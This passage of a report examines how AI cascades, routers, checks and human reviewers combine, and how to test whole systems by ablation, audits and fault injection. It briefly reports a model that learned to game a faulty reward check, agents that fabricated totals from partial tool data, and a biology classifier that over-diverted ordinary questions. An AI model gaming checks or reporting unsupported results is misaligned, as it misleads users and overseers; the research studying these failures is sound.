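Retraining on rejected answers can leave the missed errors in place even when it works. Of the 200 wrong billing answers in the earlier example, the check catches 140, which become training examples with corrected answers. The other 60 do not, because the system treats them as right. If retraining fixes all 140 and changes nothing else, escalations fall to about 7% of questions, nearly all remaining rejections are false alarms, and the cost drops to 5.4 units, but the same 60 customers still get wrong billing answers.

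The result need not be that bad, because a lesson can carry over. A model that learns the rule for cheaper plans from one customer's corrected bill may also get another customer's bill right. Rajput and colleagues call this spillover. If the errors caught at the start make up a share d of all answers and the missed ones a share b, and each point of caught errors that training removes also takes γ points off the missed ones, the delivered error rate settles at

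b − γd

This leaves out any mistakes in the expensive model's own answers. The real experiments could not test the formula, because retraining never improved the cheap model, at either 1.5 or 7 billion parameters or with any teacher the researchers tried.

They therefore tested it in a simulation with a simple classifier in place of a language model, and a check that accepted every answer for inputs in one region. Delivered errors fell from 33% to 25% and stayed there, while the check's estimate was under 5%. With a perfect check, delivered errors fell to zero. When the training data also included the answers the check had accepted, delivered errors settled at 30%, because some of those answers were wrong and the classifier learned from them. Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that the design makes some lasting error almost inevitable. The size of the spillover is more informative, since it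 removed about a quarter of the errors that the check couldn't detect.

The studies that Gupta and Joshi survey use reinforcement learning, a riskier kind of training in which a model gets a reward whenever a check accepts its answer. The model can therefore learn to make the errors that the check misses. How much harm this does depends more on the pattern of the check's mistakes than on their number. In one study, a model trained with the rewards reversed on a random 40% of the questions still scored 72.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards.

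In another study, the check wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct check. The model had learned to earn the reward without solving the problem. Retraining a cascade by rewarding accepted answers carries the same risk, while retraining it only on corrections mostly leaves the missed errors as they were.

### Cascades that keep their quality

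Bouchard built cascades from a pool of eight models and tested them on five benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate, on average, than the best single model available for the same budget.

These results are compatible with those of Rajput and colleagues. Bouchard measured accuracy against known answers, so every missed error lowers the cascade's score. A cascade can miss many errors and still score higher than the alternative at the same budget, because that alternative is often a weaker model answering everything with no check.

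The systems also differed. Bouchard used questions with known answers to choose the models and tune the threshold, then tested the result on new questions from the same benchmark. Rajput and colleagues used a judge's yes-or-no verdict, which has no threshold to tune, and the cheap model changed between rounds of their retraining experiment. A company that has just tuned its cascade on marked examples is in Bouchard's position. As its customers' questions change, or a supplier updates a model, its position becomes more like that of Rajput and colleagues.

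Using more than two models does not seem to help much. In 118 of Bouchard's 135 comparisons, allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not improve on two, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. One reason is that a low confidence score often means the question is hard for every model, so the system pays for a better model that also gets it wrong.

Bouchard derives a formula for this effect. It uses the AUROC, which is the chance that a score ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Let the cheap model be right on a share p₁ of questions and the expensive one on a share p₂. A₁ is the AUROC of the confidence score for the cheap model's answers, and A₂ shows how well the same score predicts whether the expensive model will be right. Compared with escalating the same number of questions at random, the gain in accuracy, averaged over all escalation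 rates, is

p₁(1 − p₁)(A₁ − 0.5) − p₂(1 − p₂)(A₂ − 0.5)

Suppose the cheap model is right 70% of the time, the expensive one 85%, and A₁ is 0.8. If the score doesn't predict whether the expensive model is right (A₂ = 0.5), the gain is 6.3 percentage points. If it predicts this as well as it does for the cheap model (A₂ = 0.8), the gain is only 2.5 points. A developer who tests the score only on the cheap model's answers would see no difference between the two cases.

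A confidence score can also be accurate on average but useless for choosing which questions to escalate. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a cheap model that is right 90% of the time, an expensive one that is right 99% of the time, and a score of 90% for every question. The score is perfectly calibrated, meaning it matches how often the cheap model is right, but it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. To reach 98% accuracy, a router would have to send 89% of questions to the expensive model. Even if that model cost 25 times as much as the cheap one, the router would save only about 11%.

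A system can be said to "keep quality" and still make many more errors. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that if the expensive model is right 99% of the time, a target of 95% of its quality allows accuracy to fall to about 94%. Errors would rise from 1% to almost 6% of answers. An average can also hide a group of users who always get a wrong answer. If the cheap model is right on 99% of questions but fails on every question about one drug interaction, it meets a 99% accuracy target but is dangerous to patients who ask about that interaction.

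### When a router fails

Routers have also failed in widely used products. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router based this choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this".

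On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had broken the day before and been out of service for part of the day, and that as a result "GPT-5 seemed way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He also announced changes to how the router chooses a model and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Because users still received answers during the failure, it looked to them like a bad model rather than an outage.

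A working router can also make mistakes that its operator doesn't see. OpenAI trained this one on three kinds of evidence: when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. A user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to switch and may prefer it, so only the measurements of correctness can expose that error.

In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and those on its cheapest subscription to reasoning models, according to a release note quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users now got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default. The router had brought many people to the slower reasoning models. Use of reasoning among free users had risen from under 1% to 7%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

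Anthropic later launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that, as a precaution against misuse, passed almost all biology questions to a less capable model, including ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that had reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. A false alarm from this classifier gave the user a weaker model's answer, whereas in a cascade built to save money, the company pays for an extra call and the user usually gets a better model's answer.

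## Do people check less when a system says it has checked?

The person who reads an answer is often the last check on it, and that person also misses some errors. Suppose the phone company's assistant drafts 1,000 replies, 100 of them wrong, and the clerks who read them catch 70 of the errors. The other 30 reach customers. The company then adds a wrapper that cuts the errors in the drafts to 40. If the clerks now catch only 20% of them, 32 reach customers, slightly more than before.

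The wrapper leaves 40% of the errors, so it helps as long as the share of errors that the clerks miss stays below 2.5 times its old value. That share was 30%, so the limit here is 75%. The clerks in this example exceed that limit, so the company is worse off with the wrapper.

The clerks' catch rate can also fall without anyone becoming careless, because a wrapper may remove the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones. If it removes only errors the clerks would have caught, the same 30 still reach customers. To test whether people check less, an experiment has to give them the same errors with and without the machine's help.

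### Eighty students and an unreliable co-pilot

Researchers who study how people work with machines distinguish automation bias, which is accepting a machine's wrong advice, from complacency, which is checking less often because a machine is monitoring. Some use "automation bias" for both, as Skitka does in *Automation*, a report to NASA on a series of experiments from the 1990s.

In the first of these, 80 students flew a simulated plane. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half also had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

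Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

The aid still improved the overall result because its prompts were usually right. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others. But the aid was right on 88 of the 100, so a student and the aid together did about as well as the aid would have done alone.

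On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overestimating it doesn't explain these errors. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes similar behavior by professional pilots in a simulated flight. When a warning system falsely reported an engine fire, nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. If a company asks its clerks whether they still read every reply, their answers may also be sincere but wrong.

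### Citations and trust

A citation suggests that someone could check the answer, and perhaps that someone has. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant links, while others saw links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

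Average trust on a ten-point scale was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but the evidence is weak. In their analysis, a citation raised trust by 0.39 points, but if the citation was random, trust fell by 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13. When participants checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations.

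Participants looked at a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%). Looking meant moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. Participants who found a random link didn't trust the chatbot less on later questions.

Ding and colleagues measured how people felt about the answers, and a rise of a third of a point may not change what anyone does. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured decisions by having 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer from a model that retrieves and cites medical sources. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the model's answer.

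The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers (51%) and changed 23 of their right answers to wrong ones (4.4%). At those rates, the help would reduce errors for any physician who is wrong on more than about 8% of questions.

The breaks depended heavily on the citations. The table covers the cases where physician and model disagreed and one of them was right.

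| | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Model wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians had reason to pay attention to the citations. The model was right on 93% of questions where most of the physicians judged that at least one source supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. But when a wrong answer had a convincing source, most of the physicians who had started out right failed to catch the error.

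The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't assign the support at random. A physician who was already inclined to change their mind may have read the source more generously. The figures therefore don't prove that the citation caused the change of mind.

### When the machine's advice is wrong

Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning the bad advice at random. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises one in which 44 physicians worked on six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. For one group, the researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and the group with the planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

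Wrong explanations may also do more harm than right ones do good. In a trial of 111 medical students new to diagnosis, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over no explanation. In a study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations raised lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures apply to the same starting accuracy, the explanations do net harm only when the AI is wrong more than about 38% of the time, so a reasonably accurate system would still help on average.

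The physicians in the Columbia study stayed accurate even when the AI's advice was bad, so expertise seems to offer some protection. A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found that this protection is only partial. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

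| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions did not come from a real product, and few hospitals would keep one that was wrong 30% of the time. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested an actual system and found much less harm. Pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's prediction in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), and improved more often than that.

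Much of this difference comes from how the percentages are calculated. The pathology model was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 observations, so readers had little bad advice to accept. Twelve observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, which is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of the wrong predictions. The 10% figure is the relevant one for how often readers miss the model's errors, and it is still far lower than the radiologists' rate.

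*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, looked for signs of copying in doctors' notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors with the chatbot's help from those of doctors without it. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial didn't plant errors, so it can't show how many the doctors would have caught.

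The most direct test would attach a "verified" label to some answers, leave it off otherwise identical ones, and compare how often people check each. None of these experiments did this. Citations and explanations are the closest substitutes, but they also contain real information. The aid in Skitka's simulator comes closer in one respect, because its silence implied that nothing needed attention, much as a missing warning does when people know that a wrapper flags bad answers.

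### Can a backup make a system less safe?

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, made a broader argument about backups of every kind. After the September 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, and he warned that adding them could make the sites less secure.

An extra part can bring down all the others. Sagan's example, quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is a jet engine that catches fire and destroys the rest of the aircraft. He assumes that 40% of engine failures do this. If each engine also has a 1% chance of failing on a flight, and the plane can fly on one engine, the chance of a crash is 1.0% with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three. The second engine helps because it covers for ordinary failures. With two engines, ordinary failures so rarely cause a crash that a third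 engine adds little except another possible fire. According to Sagan, Boeing put two engines on the 777 after an analysis like this.

People also work less carefully when they know that others are checking, which Sagan calls social shirking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault, though one crash isn't enough evidence for that.

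Finally, a backup can encourage people to take more risk. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers worried that cold weather would stop a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets from working. Four senior managers at the company that built the rocket first supported a delay, then changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold disabled both seals. Sagan blames confidence in the backup, but other scholars blame pressure to launch or a gradual acceptance of faults. A company would make the same mistake of relying on a backup if it let its billing assistant issue refunds because a judge reviews them, and the judge misread the refund policy in the same way as the assistant.

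### How much do people really shirk?

Whether extra checkers do harm depends on how much less careful each one makes the others, and Sagan had no measurements of this. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much the answer changes with the size of the assumed effect. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each extra guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming the guards otherwise act independently.

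| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard multiplies by 0.85 | Each extra guard multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A team of six is useless under the first assumption and almost never fails under the last. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think that each guard's effectiveness falls to zero. He also lists reasons why larger numbers might help, such as guards being readier to fight when they think they can win. He thinks Sagan gave a warning rather than a proof, and that mock attacks could supply the missing data.

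Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* uses a computer simulation to model all three dangers at a guarded site. Hiring more guards backfired when it also let in more infiltrators, and shirking made this worse. Risk-taking alone didn't make the system backfire but left it more exposed to infiltrators. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but not that the effects are large, because Ghaffarzadegan had to choose their size. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) argues that the earlier article exaggerated the pitfalls. He divides related failures into those where one part's failure causes another's and those with a shared outside cause, and illustrates both with the service record of airliner engines.

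Skitka tested the effect of a second human checker in another flight simulator experiment, in which 48 students worked alone and 48 pairs shared the monitoring. The pairs missed about as many silent events as the single students and followed about as many wrong instructions. Two equally careful people working independently should have done much better than one, so something offset the benefit of the second person. The students may have shirked when they shared the task, or the second student may have been distracted by a page of multiplication problems they also had to solve. Any shirking did not outweigh the benefit of a second person, since the pairs did no worse than the single students.

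Layers often improve safety, even when they are far from independent. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, three programs deciding by majority vote failed about a seventeenth as often as a single program. Chanda's physicians, working with a model that was often wrong, corrected nearly five errors for every one they introduced. But programs can't check less carefully because another check exists, and physicians who had just committed to an answer had little chance to. The risk is greater with a clerk who opens a finished reply, sees that two checks have passed it, and has 60 more to read before lunch.

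### Warnings that people learn to ignore

A wrapper that warns too often can cause the opposite problem. People who have seen many false alarms stop responding to any alarms, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. Ignoring alarms can be sensible when most of them are false.

Suppose the billing wrapper attaches a warning to each answer it rejects and leaves the decision to a clerk. The check still misses 30% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. If the model is wrong on 10% of questions, 70 of the 115 warnings per 1,000 questions are correct. If a better model is wrong on only 1%, about 7 of 57 are correct, or one in eight. If a wrong bill costs $20, looking into a warning prevents an average loss of about $12 with the old model and $2.50 with the new one, and takes $5 of the clerk's time. Ignoring the new model's warnings therefore saves the company money, but it also lets those 7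 errors through.

A less sensitive check may then stop more errors. Suppose a stricter threshold for warnings finds only 5 of the 10 errors but cuts false alarms to 1% of right answers, so that one warning in three is correct. If clerks act on 80% of these warnings, but acted on only 20% when one in eight was correct, they now stop 4 errors instead of 1.4.

People don't always learn to ignore bad warnings from clinical software. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which wrong alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall. In another study, clinicians accepted a quarter of a machine's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and a tenth of the cases led to unnecessary drugs. False alarms lead people to ignore a warning only when they can see that it was false. A busy doctor can easily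 follow an alert to change a prescription, and the mistake may not come to light for weeks, if ever.

### What gets people to check again

Reminders to check have a poor record. In Skitka's experiment with single students and pairs, half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, but it had no effect. Because the word appeared beside every instruction, it didn't show which ones to doubt. Telling students during training that they must verify each instruction didn't significantly help either.

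Training about the bias itself worked better. One group learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what the two kinds of error look like and how to avoid them. These students obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events the aid didn't flag. A trained person can question an instruction on the screen, but has nothing to prompt a check when the aid gives no alert or an answer arrives without a warning. The physicians with 20 hours of AI training also remained vulnerable to errors planted in ChatGPT's answers, though that trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

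Explanations don't reliably stop people from trusting wrong output. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and adding visual explanations didn't remove the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check.

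This suggests making the check easier, such as by showing the relevant passage beside each claim. But Chanda's physicians had the cited sources in front of them and had to rate each one, and 15 of the 23 who saw support for a wrong answer still abandoned a correct one. Easier checking helps only if the evidence on the screen would reveal the error. More links do seem to prompt more checking. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 58% of participants who saw five citations checked at least one during the session, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Some of that difference may be accidental, because a mouse is more likely to pass over one of five links than a single link, and the researchers didn't test whether the extra checking caught any mistakes.

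Another option is to have people record their own answer before they see the machine's. Any disagreement then becomes visible, and the person has an answer of their own to defend. Chanda and colleagues used this order for every question, so they can't say how much it helped. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements did better than conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI working alone. Having a person write every answer first also loses much of the time the machine was meant to save, so a company answering thousands of billing questions could do it only for a sample or for questions where a mistake would be most expensive.

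## How should the whole system be tested?

A team can test every part of a composed system accurately and still not know how many wrong answers reach the user. Suppose the phone company finds that its billing model answers 98% of questions correctly when it has the right policy page, and that its search finds the right page for 95% of test queries. In use, the model rewrites each customer's question before the search runs, and the search finds the right page for only 80% of these rewritten queries. The tests missed this drop because neither of them used rewritten queries.

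Because of shared errors and retries, the whole system's accuracy also can't be calculated from the separate scores of the model and its checks. Two checks that each miss 30% of errors can together miss anything from none to 30%, depending on how many of the same errors they miss. If the system retries until a check accepts an answer, the accuracy of the delivered answers differs from both the model's score and the check's.

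A good score for the whole system can also hide a faulty part. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from a Singapore government agency, gives the example of an app that answers correctly even though its search returned irrelevant documents. The guidelines recommend testing the whole application first and then its parts, both by testing each one alone and by switching each one off.

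### A reranker that made answers less stable

*QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) describes a coupling of this kind in a company's live assistant. Two models interpreted each question, a search fetched documents, a reranker put them in order of relevance, and another model wrote the answer. The researchers compared repeated runs of the same question, with the models set to vary as little as possible, and scored how much each part's output changed, with 0 meaning no change.

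The reranker scored 0.538, about twice the score of the next part, the search (0.281). When the output of one of the first two models changed, the reranker's output changed nine times as much on average. The final answers changed only about a third as much as the reranker's output. The reranker was adding a lot of variation with little visible benefit, so the team tried removing it. Nilayam and Nayak report that the answers became better, steadier and faster, but they don't say by how much. They argue that a standard test of the reranker would have shown it working as intended, but they don't report running one.

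A stable component can still be inaccurate. For example, a search that returned the same outdated page every time would score a perfect 0. The team used the measurements to identify which part to suspect, and found in the removal test that the system didn't need it.

In a second assistant, Nilayam and Nayak changed the prompt of the part that rewrites questions. The system then took a different route through its later steps in 37.5% of comparisons, compared with 12.9% when they simply repeated questions. The gap overstates the effect, because they tested the change only on questions that were already close to switching routes.

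### Running the system with and without each part

A removal test starts with a sample of real questions. People who know the billing policy work out the right answers without seeing what the model or the check produced. If the check did the scoring, it would count the errors it missed as successes, which is why the cascade's dashboard showed 3%. The team then runs the model alone, the full system, and versions that each leave out one part, using the same questions. Where possible, the team should save the model's first drafts and give the same drafts to every version, so that variation between drafts isn't mistaken for an effect of the wrapper.

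The table shows such a test for the billing assistant. The assumed costs per question are 1 unit each for the model and the check, and 10 units for the fallback.

| Per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer | Fixes | Breaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 900 | 100 | 0 | – | – | 1,000 |
| Full system | 926 | 74 | 0 | 35 | 9 | 3,150 |
| No fallback, rejected answers blocked | 855 | 30 | 115 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |

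The version without the fallback delivers the fewest wrong answers and also the fewest right ones, so reporting only one of those columns would mislead readers. Average delay can also mislead them. If the model takes 2 seconds, the check takes 1 and the fallback takes 10, the average wait is about 4 seconds, but 885 customers wait 3 seconds and 115 wait 13.

Removing one part at a time can make two useful parts look useless. If two checks catch the same 70 errors, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lets all 70 through. Parts that may overlap therefore also need to be removed together. *Harness^2* (2026) found that removing each group of components it tested from an agent's harness lowered the score, but notes that this doesn't establish that the effects are additive.

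A part can also look harmful because another part is missing. *Affordance Agent Harness* (2026) describes an image-analysis system with a verifier and several extra skills. Without the verifier, the system scored lower on one dataset than a simple version with only two skills. A team that tested the extra skills before building the verifier might have discarded them.

The result also depends on the task. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that builds checks for agents' work. Removing the part that supplies domain-specific rules lowered the system's score from 0.787 to 0.472 on customer-service conversations but did not change it on software repairs.

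An average may also hide the errors that a check is meant to stop. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) removed the checks on an agent's actions and compared the results task by task. It found 16 tasks that ended in the worst possible score only without the checks. In 12 of them, the action that caused the failure was the one the check would have flagged. Each version ran only once, so chance may account for some of the 16.

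### Are 35 fixes and 9 breaks more than luck?

The exact McNemar test answers this question for two systems that worked on the same inputs. It uses only the 44 questions on which the model alone and the full system got different results. The other 956 were right both times or wrong both times, so they don't favour either version. If the wrapper made no difference overall, each of the 44 would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like 44 tosses of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 35 to 9, in either direction, is

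2 × [C(44, 0) + C(44, 1) + … + C(44, 9)] / 2⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0001

where C(44, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 44. That is about one in 9,400, so luck is a poor explanation.

The wrapper removed 26 errors per 1,000 questions, or 2.6 percentage points, but the size of the improvement is uncertain, with a standard 95% interval of about 1.3 to 3.9 points. A sample of 100 questions might have produced 4 fixes and 1 break. Luck alone gives a split at least that uneven 37.5% of the time, so the smaller test would not have shown whether the wrapper helps.

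Better models need larger tests because the versions being compared differ on fewer questions. With the model that is wrong on 1% of questions, the same wrapper makes about 4 fixes and 10 breaks per 1,000, a net increase of about 6 errors. McNemar's test gives p = 0.18 for those counts, which is too weak to establish that the wrapper does harm.

Running the same 100 questions ten times doesn't give 1,000 independent results. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) makes this point about its own repeated runs. In one comparison, removing part of an agent's instructions changed the outcome on 579 of 2,133 tasks, 470 in one direction and 109 in the other, for a net difference of 16.9 percentage points. Treating each task as independent would give a 95% interval of about 15 to 19 points. The paper groups tasks by floorplan, because tasks that share one may succeed or fail together, and reports a wider interval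 of 13.2 to 20.3 points. Billing questions about the same promotion would need similar grouping.

### Estimating the errors a check misses

A company can estimate how many errors its check accepts by having people audit a random sample of accepted answers. Suppose the billing company audits 300 of the 885 answers that passed and finds 10 wrong. That suggests about 30 wrong answers among all 885. If a review of the 115 rejected answers finds that 70 were wrong, there were about 100 errors in total, and the check missed about 30% of them.

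An audit that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If a share p of accepted answers is wrong, the chance of drawing n correct ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n answers with no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. If an audit of 3,000 answers finds no errors, the limit is about 0.1%.

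The other method is to plant known wrong answers and count how many the check accepts. If it catches all of 30 planted errors, its missed-error rate could still be as high as about 10% under the rule. This is a limit on the share of wrong answers that the check accepts, unlike the audit's limit, which is on the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

IMDA's guidelines underestimate how many prompts it takes to detect rare errors. They state that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, but that many gives only a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 prompts, and raising it to 99.99% takes about 92,000.

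Planting errors still takes less work than an audit as a way to find weaknesses in a check, because an audit of a good system finds few errors. *EnterpriseSynth* (2026) describes a check on sequences of software calls that accepted all 45 correct sequences in a test. When the researchers planted errors, the first version of the check caught only 57% to 80% of them. After they repaired the gaps, it caught 43 of 44 corrupted sequences (98%). With a sample that small, the true rate of missed errors could still be about 10%, and errors used to repair a check are a poor test of how well it will catch new ones.

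Tests that use planted errors can make a check look worse than it is. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), researchers planted 150 errors in 30 documents and asked models to review them. If a model found a real defect that was already in a document, the scoring counted it as a false alarm, because the answer key listed only the planted errors.

Planted errors can also make the check look better than it is, which is the more dangerous bias. A programmer who plants errors tends to choose ones that are easy to describe, such as a bill for $600 instead of $60. The model's own errors, such as splitting the month and billing $50, come with plausible reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both people and models had more trouble noticing a missing step in an argument than a contradiction or an invented fact, so a test set without missing steps would overstate how well the check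 works.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) provides indirect evidence, having found that training models on artificial errors did not teach them to correct their own. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing a check on outputs from the model it will work with. A company can collect such outputs from complaints and past audits, though complaints leave out errors that customers never noticed.

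Neither method reveals much about how the system would withstand a deliberate attack. Suppose a check misses 1% of randomly chosen errors, and the ones it misses are all the errors in bills containing a certain phrase. Ordinary customers will rarely trigger the fault, but someone who discovers the phrase can trigger it every time. Finding such faults takes testers who actively search for them.

### Breaking parts on purpose

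Fault injection means making a part fail under controlled conditions to see what reaches the user. As *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains, it is a standard way to test dependable systems, and some engineers inject faults into live services. For the billing assistant, a first set of faults might look like this:

| Fault | Safe result | Unsafe result |
|---|---|---|
| The judge times out | The answer waits or goes to a clerk | The customer gets an unjudged answer |
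| The judge approves everything | An alarm reports that rejections have stopped | The dashboard shows an improvement |
| The policy search finds nothing | The question goes to a clerk | The model answers from memory |
| The policy search returns half a page | The system detects the missing half | The model bills from the half it has |

The first row shows whether the system fails open or closed. The last row describes the hardest fault to handle. *AgentCheck* (2026) altered the responses that tools sent to five agents. The agents coped in about nine in ten tests when a tool visibly failed, but in only about half when it returned bad data.

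*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* found the same pattern in 2,100 runs on 30 tasks with real files and databases. Agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 38.3% of runs with partial data and in 15.3% of runs where the operating system denied access to a file. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

The researchers then added a wrapper, in which a stronger model monitored the agent's steps and a program compared the final answer with the tools' outputs. Across all faults, right answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and false answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With partial data, false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The wrapper acted only after an error appeared, and partial data produces no error, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. A test with only faults that produce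 errors would have made the wrapper look much better.

The wrapper also had a drawback for one agent that didn't show in the overall figures. With the wrapper, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave false answers 6.9 percentage points less often, but it also gave right answers 5.7 points less often. An early version of the wrapper, which relied on a model's judgment of the final answer, was worse, rejecting 46 wrong answers and 39 right ones.

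A team also has to confirm that the fault took effect. In 118 of the 2,100 runs without the wrapper, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In 84 of the 307 runs where the partial-data fault triggered, it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. A team can learn little from those runs about how an agent recovers.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out a subtler mistake in reading the results. In one of its tests, an airline's system reports that it has changed a booking when it hasn't. An agent that repeats this to the customer may have ignored contrary evidence, or it may never have looked up the booking. In 44 of the runs where an agent relied on a fault, the agent also saw contrary evidence. It saw that evidence before first using the false information in only 17 of those runs, and too late in the other 27. An agent that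 never looked up the booking needs a rule that makes it check, while one that looked and ignored the result needs a wrapper that can block its answer.

The choice of faults also matters, because a system can pass many tests for failures that rarely happen. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix of faults on 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes in 1,774 open-source projects that connect models to tools. It also varies whether a fault is permanent, temporary or intermittent, which matters because a retry can get past a temporary fault but not a permanent one.

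### What 150 incidents can support

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, offer a broader list of failures to induce in testing. They sorted 150 incidents into 23 failure modes and put these in five groups by where each failure began.

| Origin | Incidents | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | An outdated search index |
| Generation | 31 | Invented content when the documents are poor |
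| Tools | 29 | A slow tool that holds up the other parts |
| Orchestration (the rules that connect the parts) | 28 | Endless retries |
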